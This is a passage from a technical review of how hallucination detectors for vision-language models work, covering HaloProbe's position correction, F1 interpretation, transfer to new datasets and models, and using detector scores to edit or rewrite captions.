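This analysis averaged attention over all heads in layers 5 to 18, which is also SVAR's default range, but single heads can still be informative. HaloProbe, a trained classifier built by Zohrabi and colleagues, keeps the heads separate. It uses attention and output statistics instead of hidden states. For each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, it takes the mean and entropy of the attention to the 20 most attended image patches, both at the object's token and one step later. Adding three measures of output confidence and the mention's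 position and repetition brings the total to 4,102 numbers.

### HaloProbe's correction

Position helps predict hallucinations in ordinary captions, so discarding it would waste information. But a classifier may learn this easy clue and neglect the harder ones. HaloProbe therefore uses two classifiers and combines their estimates.

One classifier estimates f, the probability that a mention is correct, from the internal evidence, position and repetition. Zohrabi and colleagues balance its training data by sampling the rarer class more often, so that there are equally many correct and hallucinated examples at each position and repetition count, and position alone can't predict the label. The other classifier estimates g, the probability that a mention is correct given only its position and repetition count, from data with the natural proportions of correct and hallucinated mentions.

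To combine them, let x be the internal evidence and e the position and repetition. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the mention is correct:

P(correct | x, e) / P(hallucinated | x, e) = [P(x | correct, e) / P(x | hallucinated, e)] × [P(correct | e) / P(hallucinated | e)]

In the balanced data, the last factor is 1 because both labels are equally common for every e. The odds from the balanced classifier, f / (1 − f), therefore equal the factor before it, which measures how strongly the internal evidence favours "correct". In natural captions, the last factor is g / (1 − g). If p is the probability that the mention is correct in a natural caption, then:

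p / (1 − p) = f / (1 − f) × g / (1 − g)

Solving for p gives:

p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose the internal evidence is against a mention, with f = 0.3, but the mention comes early in the caption, where 90% of such mentions are correct, so g = 0.9. Then p = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, and the detector accepts the word. If the mention came late in the caption, with the same evidence but g = 0.5, p would be 0.3 and the detector would reject it.

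The formula separates position from the other evidence but still uses position, which is appropriate for captions in the usual order. If a user asks for small objects first, the old g is wrong and would make early hallucinations harder to detect. Because the classifiers are separate, a developer could then refit g, which has only two inputs, and leave f unchanged.

### Reading an F1 score of 0.941

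On COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zohrabi and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.941, an accuracy of 90.0% and an AUROC of 0.935. The F1 score is high partly because it treats correct objects as the positive class. A detector that calls every object correct catches no hallucinations, but its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of objects that are correct. If that share is 84%, its F1 score is 2 × 0.84 × 1 / (0.84 + 1), or about 0.91.

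HaloProbe's reported precision of 92.5% and recall of 95.8% are for correct mentions, but they can be used to estimate how well it detects hallucinations. Suppose 846 of 1,000 mentions are correct, which matches HaloProbe's 84.6% accuracy when Zohrabi and colleagues replaced all its inputs with noise. HaloProbe would then accept about 810 of the correct mentions and 66 of the 154 hallucinated ones. It would catch 88 hallucinations, or 57%, and wrongly flag 36 correct mentions. About 71% of its flags would be right, and its F1 score for hallucinations would be roughly 0.64.

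The comparison with earlier detectors has a similar problem. Three of the four earlier results come from 200 images selected to provoke hallucinations. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for them imply that only about 54% of the objects in that test were correct. Calling every object correct would give an F1 score of about 0.70 there, much lower than on HaloProbe's test, and the best of the three detectors scored 0.81. The different proportions of correct objects make it doubtful that F1 and accuracy are directly comparable, although Zohrabi and colleagues think the results are. The fairest comparison is with an earlier network that was trained on attention to the image and tested on random COCO images. HaloProbe's AUROC of 0.935 is a smaller but more believable improvement over that network's 0.902.

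### What trained detectors learn about position

The Princeton study by Chen and colleagues excluded trained classifiers, so its results may not apply to them. A classifier might use position even more than a formula does, because training reinforces any clue that helps prediction. But it might also find better evidence that the formulas miss. Zohrabi and colleagues provide some of the measurements needed to test these possibilities.

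HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.817 when it used only position and repetition, with noise in place of all internal features. It had 0.921 with only the internal features and 0.935 with everything. The small gain from adding position and repetition may understate how much position contributes, because attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer, so a classifier can partly recover position from the attention values.

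A better test is to give the detector a test set in which position doesn't predict the label. Zohrabi and colleagues did this for the classifier that estimates f, trained either on natural or on balanced data:

| Training data | AUROC, natural test set | AUROC, balanced test set | Accuracy, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.922 | 0.876 | 72.5% |
| Balanced | 0.923 | 0.877 | 77.6% |

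Balancing the test set lowered the AUROC by about 0.046. The classifier kept nearly 90% of its advantage over guessing, so it had learned much more than position. Balancing the training set as well made almost no difference to the ranking. It raised accuracy on the balanced test set by 5 points, but that may mainly reflect a better threshold, since a classifier trained on mostly correct objects accepts too many mentions when half are hallucinated.

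The detector did much worse on cases where position is misleading. Zohrabi and colleagues built a test from hallucinated objects at tokens 10 to 30 and correct objects at tokens 110 to 130. A classifier with ordinary training got 52.7% right, hardly better than guessing. HaloProbe with its correction got 62.3%, which is better but still poor. In most of these cases, g must have pushed the score toward the wrong answer. The reported figures don't show how well f would have done on its own.

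A detector can therefore have a high AUROC on a balanced test set and still nearly fail on these unusual cases. It may separate most mentions well but too readily classify early words as correct. Readers can't see this from an accuracy figure for ordinary captions, because early hallucinations are rare in them.

Evidence about hidden-state probes is less direct. For Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO, Wang and Lai's linear probe with real labels reached an AUROC of 0.929, far above the 0.739 that Chen and colleagues got from position. Some of this gap may come from label errors, because Chen and colleagues removed the word "orange" and Wang and Lai trained on the official annotations. Still, position alone is very unlikely to explain the probe's whole score. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wang and Lai's label-free scorer reached 0.873 and position reached 0.834. The two studies used different captions, so with a difference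 this small, it is uncertain which method would score higher on the same captions.

Position could affect that scorer through visual drift, one of its four training signals. Wang and Lai based this signal on earlier findings that visual information fades as the text gets longer. If it fades steadily, a mug mentioned late will have more drift than one mentioned early, and the pseudo-labels will partly reflect position. A test on mentions matched for position would show how large this effect is.

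Answer-level probes at the query token can't have this problem, because they make their prediction before the model generates the caption. They have other shortcuts, such as recognising the type of question in the mixed benchmarks that Kogilathota and colleagues used.

### Position baselines and balanced tests

The easiest remedy, which Chen and colleagues recommend, is to report the token-position baseline beside every new detector. The baseline needs only the caption and the labels, which the researcher already has. For a fair comparison, it should use the same mentions as the detector, and studies that count repeated mentions should add repetition to the baseline.

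A detector can beat the baseline and still use position, so it also helps to measure what the detector adds to position. Chen and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5-13B by training logistic regressions on growing sets of scores. Position alone had an AUPRC of 0.51, and adding SVAR and PAS raised it only to 0.53. Adding CL and GLSim, then IC, then two scores based on output probabilities raised it in turn to 0.61, 0.66 and 0.71. The output probabilities were the weakest detectors on their own, but their errors differed from those of the other scores. On Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, however, SVAR and PAS added substantially to position.

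The same comparison would work for a hidden-state probe. A researcher could fit one classifier on position alone and another on position plus the probe's score, then compare them on new images. The researcher should also report AUROC on a test set balanced by position, as Zohrabi and colleagues did. Balancing the training data is worth trying too, but their results suggest that it mostly improves decisions in unusual cases and does little for the overall ranking. Early hallucinations are also rare, so balanced training repeats the same few examples many times, and a large classifier could memorise them.

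Tests for position don't show whether a detector uses the photograph, so the blank-image test is still necessary. A probe could pass them all and still rely on the fact that spoons are often hallucinated. Replacing the photograph with a grey image would reveal this, because the word "spoon" would still be in the text and the probe would keep much of its performance.

### Training on image contrasts

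A detector can also learn from blank images. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained an answer-level probe that reads the final layer at the query token and estimates the probability that the coming answer is correct. They argue that a probe trained only on normal inputs cannot learn what a hidden state looks like when the image contributed nothing.

During training, the model processes each question twice, once with its real image and once with a black image of the same size. The same small network scores both states. If the model answered correctly with the real image, the training adds a ranking penalty:

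penalty = max(0, γ − (p_real − p_blank))

Here p_real and p_blank are the network's confidence with the real and the black image, and γ is the smallest gap it should leave between them. With γ = 0.2 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. If the confidence for the black image falls to 0.6 or lower, the penalty disappears. Wrong answers get no such penalty, because they are wrong whether or not the model used the image. Two more terms train the network to predict correctness and to give accurate probabilities. After training, the probe needs only the normal pass with the real image, so the contrast doesn't slow it down.

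Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested them on seven question sets, six from other sources. The average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for a network with the same design and tuning budget but without the ranking penalty or the term for accurate probabilities. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 9.3 to 7.1 percentage points.

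Removing only the ranking penalty lowered AUROC by 0.033, to 0.753. The separately tuned network scored 0.766, so part of the drop probably comes from using settings that suited the full version. The safer estimate is the full version's gain of about 0.02 over the separately tuned network. The improvement was smallest on POPE, where Khanmohammadi and colleagues think a detector can learn most of the task from language alone. On medical, financial and university-level questions, the method mainly made the probabilities more accurate and improved the ranking of answers less consistently.

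The contrast could itself introduce a shortcut, because a black image probably leaves a recognisable trace in the hidden state. The network could satisfy the penalty by detecting that trace instead of estimating how much the model relied on the image. One result suggests that the network does more than detect the trace. On questions where the model behaved as if the image made no difference, the probe's confidence was significantly more accurate than that of other detectors in 31 of 35 comparisons, even though all of these questions came with real images.

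Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the difference between the two states a proxy for visual grounding. Nearly all their tests used short answers, and only 60 of the more than 30,000 test questions were open-ended. A caption would be harder, because the text before "spoon" already describes the photograph and remains when the image is blacked out. CLOSE uses a similar contrast at object words, but only as one of the four signals used to create its training labels. To show that a mention-level probe trained directly on this contrast had learned to use the image, researchers would need to test it on mentions at matched positions.

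## Transfer to new datasets and other models

A developer may train a probe on LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs and later need it to work on blurred phone pictures, answers to questions, or a newer model. Four things can change between training and use, and they cause different problems.

| What changes | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The images | blurred photographs instead of clean ones | the hidden states look unlike the training examples |
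| The task or question format | captions instead of yes/no questions | different clues go with hallucination |
| The writer of the text | the model reads a caption that another model wrote | the text contains words the model would not have chosen |
| The model whose activations the probe reads | a probe trained on MiniGPT-4 scores states from LLaVA-1.5 | the probe's weights no longer fit the numbers |

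### New images

*VIB-Probe* tested detectors trained on clean images on images that had been rotated, blurred, or changed in brightness. These are the AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Detector | POPE, clean | POPE, altered | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output | 0.774 | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.510 |
| Last-layer probe | 0.947 | 0.769 | 0.723 | 0.632 |
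| DHCP | 0.949 | 0.848 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| VIB-Probe | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.752 | 0.738 |

The last-layer probe loses 0.18 on POPE, and VIB-Probe loses 0.08. Some loss is unavoidable because blur can obscure an object such as a spoon, leaving less evidence in the vision-language model's hidden states for any detector to use.

On captions, VIB-Probe's score falls by only 0.01 when the images are altered. The paper attributes this to the method's compression step, which is meant to discard visual noise, but a detector that hardly uses the photograph would also lose little when the photograph is blurred. Scoring the same captions with a grey image in place of each photograph would help separate these explanations. If VIB-Probe still scored about 0.74, that would suggest it is stable on altered images because it hardly uses them.

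### New tasks and question formats

Tong and colleagues trained their detector, FaithSCAN, on one question set and tested it on others. HalLoc-VQA contains errors about objects and scenes, HaloQuest includes many questions with false premises, and VQA v2 has ordinary questions about photographs. The same judge model labelled the answers in every set, so the labelling method can't explain the drops in performance on new sets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

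| Tested on | Trained on HalLoc-VQA | Trained on HaloQuest | Trained on VQA v2 | Trained on all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalLoc-VQA | 0.757 | 0.501 | 0.605 | 0.705 |
| HaloQuest | 0.438 | 0.790 | 0.713 | 0.747 |
| VQA v2 | 0.621 | 0.580 | 0.711 | 0.674 |
| POPE | 0.646 | 0.574 | 0.672 | 0.703 |

Across VQA v2, HaloQuest and HalLoc-VQA, AUROC is between 0.71 and 0.79 when the detector is trained and tested on the same dataset, but averages 0.58 when it is trained on one and tested on another. The size of the drop depends on the datasets. A detector trained on VQA v2 does about as well on HaloQuest as on VQA v2, while one trained on HaloQuest is at chance on HalLoc-VQA.

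A detector trained on HalLoc-VQA and tested on HaloQuest has an AUROC below 0.5 (0.393 for LLaVA-NeXT), so it tends to rank correct answers as riskier than hallucinated ones. One possible reason is that the correct answer to a HaloQuest question often rejects the question's premise. A detector trained on few such answers may score them as likely hallucinations.

FaithSCAN's more elaborate design doesn't help much on new datasets. FaithSCAN averages 0.753 and logistic regression 0.713 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but they average 0.576 and 0.574 when trained on one of the three datasets and tested on another. Tong and colleagues conclude that FaithSCAN transfers better, and it does score higher in 18 of 27 comparisons if POPE is included. But it scores much lower than logistic regression when trained on HalLoc-VQA and tested on HaloQuest, which cancels most of the gains.

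Training on all the sets brings AUROC to within about 0.05 of the same-set results. The first three rows don't measure transfer, because the training data include questions from the set being tested. POPE may be an exception, since Tong and colleagues list only a test split for it. Its score rises from 0.672 with the best single training set to 0.703 with all of them, so more varied training data probably help with new questions too.

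The probe that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained with black images transferred better, averaging 0.786 on question sets that came mostly from new sources. It had ten times as many training questions as FaithSCAN had from each set, and its test sets may also have been closer to its training data.

*VIB-Probe* trained detectors on the POPE variant that asks yes/no questions about common objects, then tested them on M-HalDetect's annotated descriptions. The last-layer probe's score fell by 32.4%, and VIB-Probe's fell by less. However, M-HalDetect is harder even without transfer. A last-layer probe trained and tested on M-HalDetect has an AUROC 18% lower and an AUPRC 26% lower than one trained and tested on POPE. More than half of the 32.4% drop may therefore come from the harder test. Comparing the transferred probe with one trained on M-HalDetect would measure the loss from transfer more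 directly.

*EnsemHalDet* reports that its method generalizes well across models and datasets, but it trains a new set of detectors for each combination of model and dataset. Its results show that the training procedure works in several settings, but they don't show whether a trained detector would work in a setting it wasn't trained for.

A detector can fail when only the prompt changes. When Chen and colleagues asked for small objects first, the detectors that depended most on token position fell to near-chance performance on the same model and images.

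### Text that another model wrote

For the same image and text, a model computes the same hidden states whether it is writing the text or reading it back. Text written by another model differs in its choice of words. When LLaVA writes a caption, it uses words to which it assigned a high probability, but another model's caption may contain "spoon" where LLaVA would almost certainly have written "knife".

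The second error is easier to detect because the word conflicts with LLaVA's prediction. A detector trained on such captions can learn to rely on this conflict, and will then miss errors that LLaVA makes confidently. The same problem can arise with datasets such as HalLoc, where GPT-4 inserted the errors.

Samuel and colleagues try to close this gap for UniProbe with a method they call self-adaptation. After UniProbe's initial training, they collect captions for a small set of Objects365 images from the model it will monitor. CHAIR automatically labels the object mentions in these captions, and UniProbe then continues training on the labeled captions.

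Further training on CHAIR's labels for the monitored model's captions adapts UniProbe to that model, but it also brings in CHAIR's mistakes, which are common for some newer models. The labels cover only objects, so this training could also weaken UniProbe's ability to find false colours or counts. A researcher could check for both problems by scoring UniProbe before and after adaptation on captions from the monitored model that people have labelled for every type of error.

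### Why a probe does not fit another model

A linear probe has one weight for each number in a hidden state, so it can't score states of a different width. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers per state, while *EnsemHalDet* lists 3,584 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when their hidden states have the same width. For example, two models might have states with only two numbers. In model A, the first number is high for hallucinated words, so a probe learns the weights (2, 0). In model B, the second number is high for hallucinated words, and the first is high for plurals. The probe from model A would flag plurals in model B, even though model B's states contain the information needed to detect hallucinated words.

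The information a probe reads usually lies along directions that combine many components of the hidden state. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same directions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically about 1/64 in magnitude. A probe trained on one model therefore measures something close to arbitrary when applied to an unrelated model.

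A probe is more likely to transfer between two vision-language models built on the same language model than between models built on different ones. Both start with the same hidden-state directions, so a probe trained on one may still partly fit the other, even though later training changes their weights.

The best token and layer to probe can also differ between models. Kogilathota and colleagues found that late query-token states were the most predictive for most models, but not all. Moving a probe to a new model therefore means checking which token and layer work best there too.

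### ComnHallu step by step

Duan and colleagues developed ComnHallu so that their detector, TruthPrInt, could work on models and images it wasn't trained on. They call the test data the "source" and the training data the "target", which is the reverse of the usual terms. In their formulas, S therefore stands for the test side and T for the training side. The method works as follows:

1. Collect hidden states from both sides. The test side needs no hallucination labels.
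2. Subtract each side's own average state, then divide each resulting vector by its length.
3. On each side, find the 64 directions along which the states vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. They form the columns of the matrices K_S and K_T.
4. Multiply the matrices to get M = K_Sᵀ K_T. Each entry of this 64 × 64 matrix is the cosine similarity between one test direction and one training direction.
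5. Convert each training state h to hᵀK_T and each test state h to hᵀK_S M. Every state now has 64 numbers.
6. Train the detector on the converted training states and apply it to the converted test states.

For example, if each state has two numbers and only one direction is kept on each side, with K_T = (1, 0) and K_S = (0.8, 0.6), then M is 0.8 and K_S M is (0.64, 0.48). The test state (0.6, 0.8) becomes 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.48, or about 0.77. If K_S were (0, 1), M would be 0 and every test state would become 0, so the detector would give them all the same score.

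K_S M can be written as K_S K_Sᵀ K_T. K_S K_Sᵀ removes everything in a test state that lies outside the test side's 64 main directions, and K_T then expresses what is left in the training model's coordinates. So ComnHallu filters the test states but doesn't rotate one model's axes to match the other's. It can help only if the two models already use similar directions.

### From MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA-1.5

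Duan and colleagues tested transfer to a new model and new images together. They trained the detector on MiniGPT-4's captions of CC-SBU images and chose thresholds that gave fixed false-alarm rates on held-out captions from the same set. They then applied the detector and its thresholds to LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO images. The detector transferred poorly with the original hidden states, but when these were processed with ComnHallu, it detected hallucinations at a rate well above its false-alarm rate.

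These results appear as curves without exact values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The test also changes both the images and the model, so it doesn't separate their effects. Testing MiniGPT-4 on COCO would measure the effect of the new images, and testing LLaVA-1.5 on CC-SBU would measure the effect of the new model.

MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 may be similar enough for the method to work. *VIB-Probe* describes both as using a version of Vicuna with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. But MiniGPT-4's version is based on LLaMA-1 and LLaVA-1.5's on Llama 2, which Meta trained separately. The shared architecture gives their hidden states the same width but doesn't guarantee similar directions in them.

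The singular values of the matrix M show how much the two sets of 64 directions overlap. They would all be 1 for identical sets, while the largest would be about 0.25 for random sets in 4,096 dimensions. Reporting these values would show whether the models have the common subspace that ComnHallu assumes.

Duan and colleagues also moved the detector from MiniGPT-4 to two models built on different language models. When TruthPrInt used the detector to change the text, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 12.0% to 6.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 13.2% to 3.2% for InternVL-2.5-8B. These results are for the whole system, which also backtracks and chooses different words. They don't show how well the detector ranked hallucinated and correct objects, or how it would have performed without alignment. A control that raised the same number of alarms at random would help separate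 the detector's contribution from the effect of rewriting.

Duan and colleagues give the widths as 4,096 for MiniGPT-4 and 3,588 for Qwen2-VL, and K_Sᵀ K_T is undefined for matrices of those sizes. They say that projecting the states into a subspace makes the dimensions equal. Projecting each model's states separately does give 64 numbers for both, but the first number for one model then has no particular relation to the first number for the other. The formula for M can't establish that relation here, so the reduction in hallucinations on Qwen2-VL isn't good evidence for the alignment method.

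### Learning a map between two models

OmniProbe, from *HalluWord*, instead learns the matching from examples and reuses a probe trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B. To apply the probe to InternVL2-4B, for example, OmniProbe runs one of InternVL2's answers through LLaVA with the same image and question. This gives every word a hidden state from each model. OmniProbe matches the words by their position in the text, since the models may split them into different tokens.

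It then fits a matrix W that predicts LLaVA's state from InternVL2's:

minimise Σ ‖W(u − μ_u) − (z − μ_z)‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here u is InternVL2's state for a word, z is LLaVA's state for the same word after compression to 256 numbers, and μ_u and μ_z are their averages. The last term keeps the weights small. W can have any number of columns, so the two models can have different widths. It can also rotate one model's directions into the other's. Fitting W requires no hallucination labels. After that, LLaVA is no longer needed, and the LLaVA probe scores InternVL2's converted states with its old threshold.

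The test used answers by six models to the same 1,500 questions, with a label for each word. These are the F1 scores:

| Model that wrote the answers | Probe trained on this model | Reused LLaVA probe | Token probability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| InternVL2-4B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
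| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | not trained | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The reused probe scores within about 0.02 of each model's own probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-4B. It scores 0.06 below the model's own probe on InternVL3.5-4B and 0.12 below on GLM-4.6V-Flash, but still does much better than token probability. These results are stronger evidence of transfer between models than the ComnHallu results, because they measure detection directly and include models of different widths and designs.

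The test questions were new but came from the same five datasets as the training questions, so the map was tested on a change of model but not a change of task. The map also learns to predict LLaVA's states, so its training does not reward keeping information that a newer model has and LLaVA lacks. This could partly explain the larger losses on InternVL3.5 and GLM.

### One observer for every model

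Another way to avoid the mismatch is to always read the same model's hidden states, whichever model wrote the text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) does this for text. A separate, frozen language model (the observer) reads a source passage followed by a sentence about it. A linear probe then reads the observer's hidden state at the final full stop and estimates whether the passage supports the sentence. The probe doesn't use the hidden states of the model that wrote the sentence, so that model can be closed.

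In one study, GPT-4.1 models wrote sentences about news articles, and a probe used the hidden states of separate observer models (Gemma-2 models and GPT-2) to detect hallucinations in them. The probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of articles. It lost little accuracy when trained on one set and tested on the other, while the F1 score of a detector based on shared words fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

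That transfer is less demanding than it sounds because, although the articles differed, the hallucinated sentences in both sets came from a prompt that asked for one made-up detail. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may contain patterns that natural hallucinations lack.

Their third dataset contains stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier fact; for example, a bald man goes for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one. If half of the endings are contradictions, flagging every ending would score 0.67. Training the smaller observer further on 1,000 correct endings and then refitting the probe raised the probe's score to 0.89. The extra training may have made the observer better at modeling the content of the stories, or it may only have fitted the observer to the style of correct endings.

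An image version needs an observer that can detect the relevant details in the photograph. If its image encoder can't distinguish a spoon from a knife handle, the observer may fail to detect the same false caption that the writer produced. The probe also needs to be trained on text from several models, with naturally occurring errors, and tested on a writer excluded from training. The observer has to process every image and answer again, which removes much of the computational savings of using a probe.

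The probes in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* already work roughly this way, with Qwen3-VL as the observer, and did about as well as a typical single judge model. Their training and test answers came from the same competition data, so this result doesn't show how well they would work on answers from a new model.

*HalluWord*'s OmniDetect trains the observer itself. It adds small trainable matrices to the language part of Qwen3.8-27B, along with a linear classifier that scores each word. In a second stage, a frozen copy of the detector receives the reference answer, and the working copy learns to match its scores without that answer. This training changes how the observer processes the text, so OmniDetect is not a probe on a frozen model.

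General-purpose models can also detect another model's hallucinations without special training. In *HalluWord*'s test, Gemini-3.8-Flash received the image, question and answer and listed the hallucinated words. Its F1 score was 0.78 on LLaVA's answers and 0.64 on Qwen3.5-4B's, compared with 0.68 and 0.48 for the reused LLaVA probe. It also beat the probes trained on each model's own labels. GPT-6.1-sol scored slightly higher on both sets of answers, but it had helped to produce the labels, so Gemini's result is the fairer comparison. A strong external model is the better detector here, but it requires running another large model on every answer.

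### Poor ranking or the wrong threshold

A detector can fail after a transfer while still ranking hallucinated cases above correct ones. For example, suppose a probe's logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is −2 for correct mentions and 0 for hallucinated ones. The probe's AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 0.33 flags 1% of the correct mentions and 37% of the hallucinated ones.

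If every logit rises by 1 on a new model, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags 9% of correct mentions and 75% of hallucinated ones. In 1,000 mentions with 100 hallucinations, false alarms rise from 9 to about 83, and the share of alarms that are right falls from 80% to 47%. If every logit falls by 1 instead, the detector catches only 9% of hallucinations. In both cases, shifting the threshold by the same amount as the logits restores the original performance.

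Choosing a threshold for a given false-alarm rate requires many correct mentions from the new setting, but no hallucinated ones. With 200 correct mentions, a 1% rate depends on just two false alarms. A developer without labels could instead adjust the threshold until it flags the same share of mentions as before, but this assumes that the new model hallucinates as often as the old one.

ComnHallu partly corrects for such shifts in hidden states by subtracting the average from each set of states. If the new model's states all differ from the old model's by the same vector, this removes the difference. It can also remove useful information, because a model that hallucinates more often may have an average state further along the hallucination direction. Comparing ComnHallu with a version that only subtracts the averages would show how much the 64 directions add.

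The F1 scores for OmniProbe don't separate errors caused by the probe from errors caused by its threshold. On GLM-4.6V-Flash, the reused probe scored 0.42 with LLaVA's threshold, while GLM's own probe scored 0.54 with a threshold chosen for GLM. A new threshold might close part of the gap. Reporting AUROC for both probes, or F1 with a threshold refitted on GLM, would show how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

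When FaithSCAN is trained on HalLoc-VQA and tested on HaloQuest, its AUROC is 0.39. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the detector tends to rank hallucinated answers as less suspect than correct ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.61, but a developer would need labelled HaloQuest answers to know to do that, and it would make more sense to use those labels to retrain the detector.

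## Acting on the score: declining, editing and rewriting

A detector helps users only when a system acts on its score, for example by declining to answer, deleting the mention of an object or making the model rewrite a sentence. If the alarm is false, the user loses a correct answer or the mention of a real object, so the proportion of alarms that are correct matters.

### How many alarms are right

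Duan and colleagues summarise their detector's performance with a likelihood ratio:

LR+ = true-positive rate / false-positive rate

For TruthPrInt's detector, this ratio is nearly 20 at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 of 1,000 object mentions were hallucinated, it would flag 20 of the hallucinated ones and 9 of the real ones. About 69% of its flags would be right, and it would miss the other 80 hallucinations.

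The same result follows from the odds. Before the detector runs, the odds that a mention is hallucinated are 100 to 900, or 1/9. A flag multiplies these odds by 20, giving 20/9, which is a probability of 69%. If only 5% of mentions were hallucinated, the odds after a flag would be 20/19, and just over half of the flags would be correct. So when a detector works equally well on a model that hallucinates less, a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

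A looser threshold catches more hallucinations but is wrong more often. In this example, a detector that flagged 10% of real mentions would raise 90 false alarms. Even if it caught all 100 hallucinations, only 53% of its flags would be right. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does with a flag.

### Declining, rerouting or reversing an answer

An answer-level probe at the query token can stop a risky answer before the model generates it. The system can then decline the question or send it to a stronger model. Kogilathota and colleagues explored this use of HALP in a preliminary study.

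HALP's published averages, a mean AUROC of 0.87 and a hallucination rate of about 11%, allow a rough estimate of the effect of rerouting flagged questions. If the scores for correct and hallucinated answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10% of correct answers catches about 62% of hallucinated ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would reroute 157, of which the first model would have answered 89 correctly. The error rate on the other 843 would fall from 11% to about 5%. Rerouting the 89 wastes some computation, but declining to answer them would lose the correct answers entirely. Nakamizo and colleagues' system lost 60% of its correct answers this way on a much harder task.

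For yes/no questions, a system can also reverse the answer. Zohrabi and colleagues gave HaloProbe the model's answer as an input and let the detector choose the final answer. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's COCO questions from 86.8% to 90.7%. On AMBER, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 88.1% for attribute questions and from 67.4% to 81.2% for relation questions.

Some of this gain may come from correcting LLaVA-1.5's bias toward answering "no". The model found only 55% of the relations that were present, so a trained classifier could improve accuracy just by changing more answers to "yes". Comparing the detector with an adjusted threshold on the model's own "yes" probability would show how much the detector adds.

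### Choosing among candidates

In a caption, the system can let the model write several versions and keep the one with the lowest risk. Zohrabi and colleagues had the model produce five candidate continuations of 20 tokens each, sampled with some randomness. HaloProbe scored the objects in each one, and the system kept the best and repeated the process from there. The score to minimise is:

S = n_hal + p_hal − β(n_corr + p_corr), with β = 0.1

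Here n_hal and n_corr are the numbers of objects the detector classifies as hallucinated and correct, and p_hal and p_corr are the sums of its confidence in those classifications. Suppose one continuation mentions a mug, a sink and a spoon, and the detector flags the spoon with a confidence of 0.8 and accepts the other two with 0.9 each. Its score is 1.8 − 0.1 × 3.8, or 1.42. A continuation that mentions only the mug scores −0.19 and is chosen because its score is lower. With β at 0.1, it takes nine or ten accepted objects to offset one flagged object, so the system will choose a much less detailed continuation over one with a flagged object.

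For LLaVA-1.5, the share of COCO captions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.0% with ordinary beam search to 25.2%. The captions stayed fluent because the model generated every word, but computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

### Deleting the flagged objects

Deletion needs only one caption. HaloProbe marks each flagged object with a dollar sign, and GPT-5 removes the marked objects and repairs the grammar without adding anything. GPT-5 receives the caption but not the photograph, so which objects are removed depends only on the detector.

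For LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.6% to 17.6%, and the share of mentions that were hallucinated from 15.2% to 5.2%. It also lowered the share of captions with a hallucination for newer models, from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5.

Zohrabi and colleagues say caption quality was preserved because F1 hardly changed, at 75.1 before and 75.2 after for LLaVA-1.5. But F1 combines precision with recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. If precision is one minus the share of hallucinated mentions, it rose from about 85% to 95%, so recall must have fallen from about 67% to 62%. This means the captions lost roughly one in thirteen of the real objects they had mentioned. In one example, the original caption lists three laptops, two keyboards, a mouse, a bowl, a cup and a bottle on a kitchen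 counter, and the edited caption mentions only the laptops.

### Stepping back to an earlier word

By the time a model writes "spoon", the sentence may already need an object. If it has written "There are also other items, including", it has to name something. TruthPrInt therefore tries to change the sentence before the object appears:

1. The model writes a sentence, and the detector checks the state before each object word.
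2. If the detector flags an object, the system looks back through the sentence for the word where the model's top choice had the lowest probability. In an example from Duan and colleagues, that word is "including".
3. It replaces this word with the model's next choice ("such" in the example) and lets the model continue from there.
4. It repeats this up to five times, then takes the version with the fewest flags. If that version still contains a flagged object, the system replaces the object word itself with the model's second choice.

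The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.6% to 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5, from 29.5% to 16.9% for MiniGPT-4 and from 23.6% to 11.1% for mPLUG-Owl2. Other studies start from about 50% for LLaVA-1.5, probably because their captions were longer, so their final figures aren't comparable with these. Most of the benefit comes from the first attempt at stepping back. In a test on MiniGPT-4, the share was 16.2% with one attempt and 15.4% with five.

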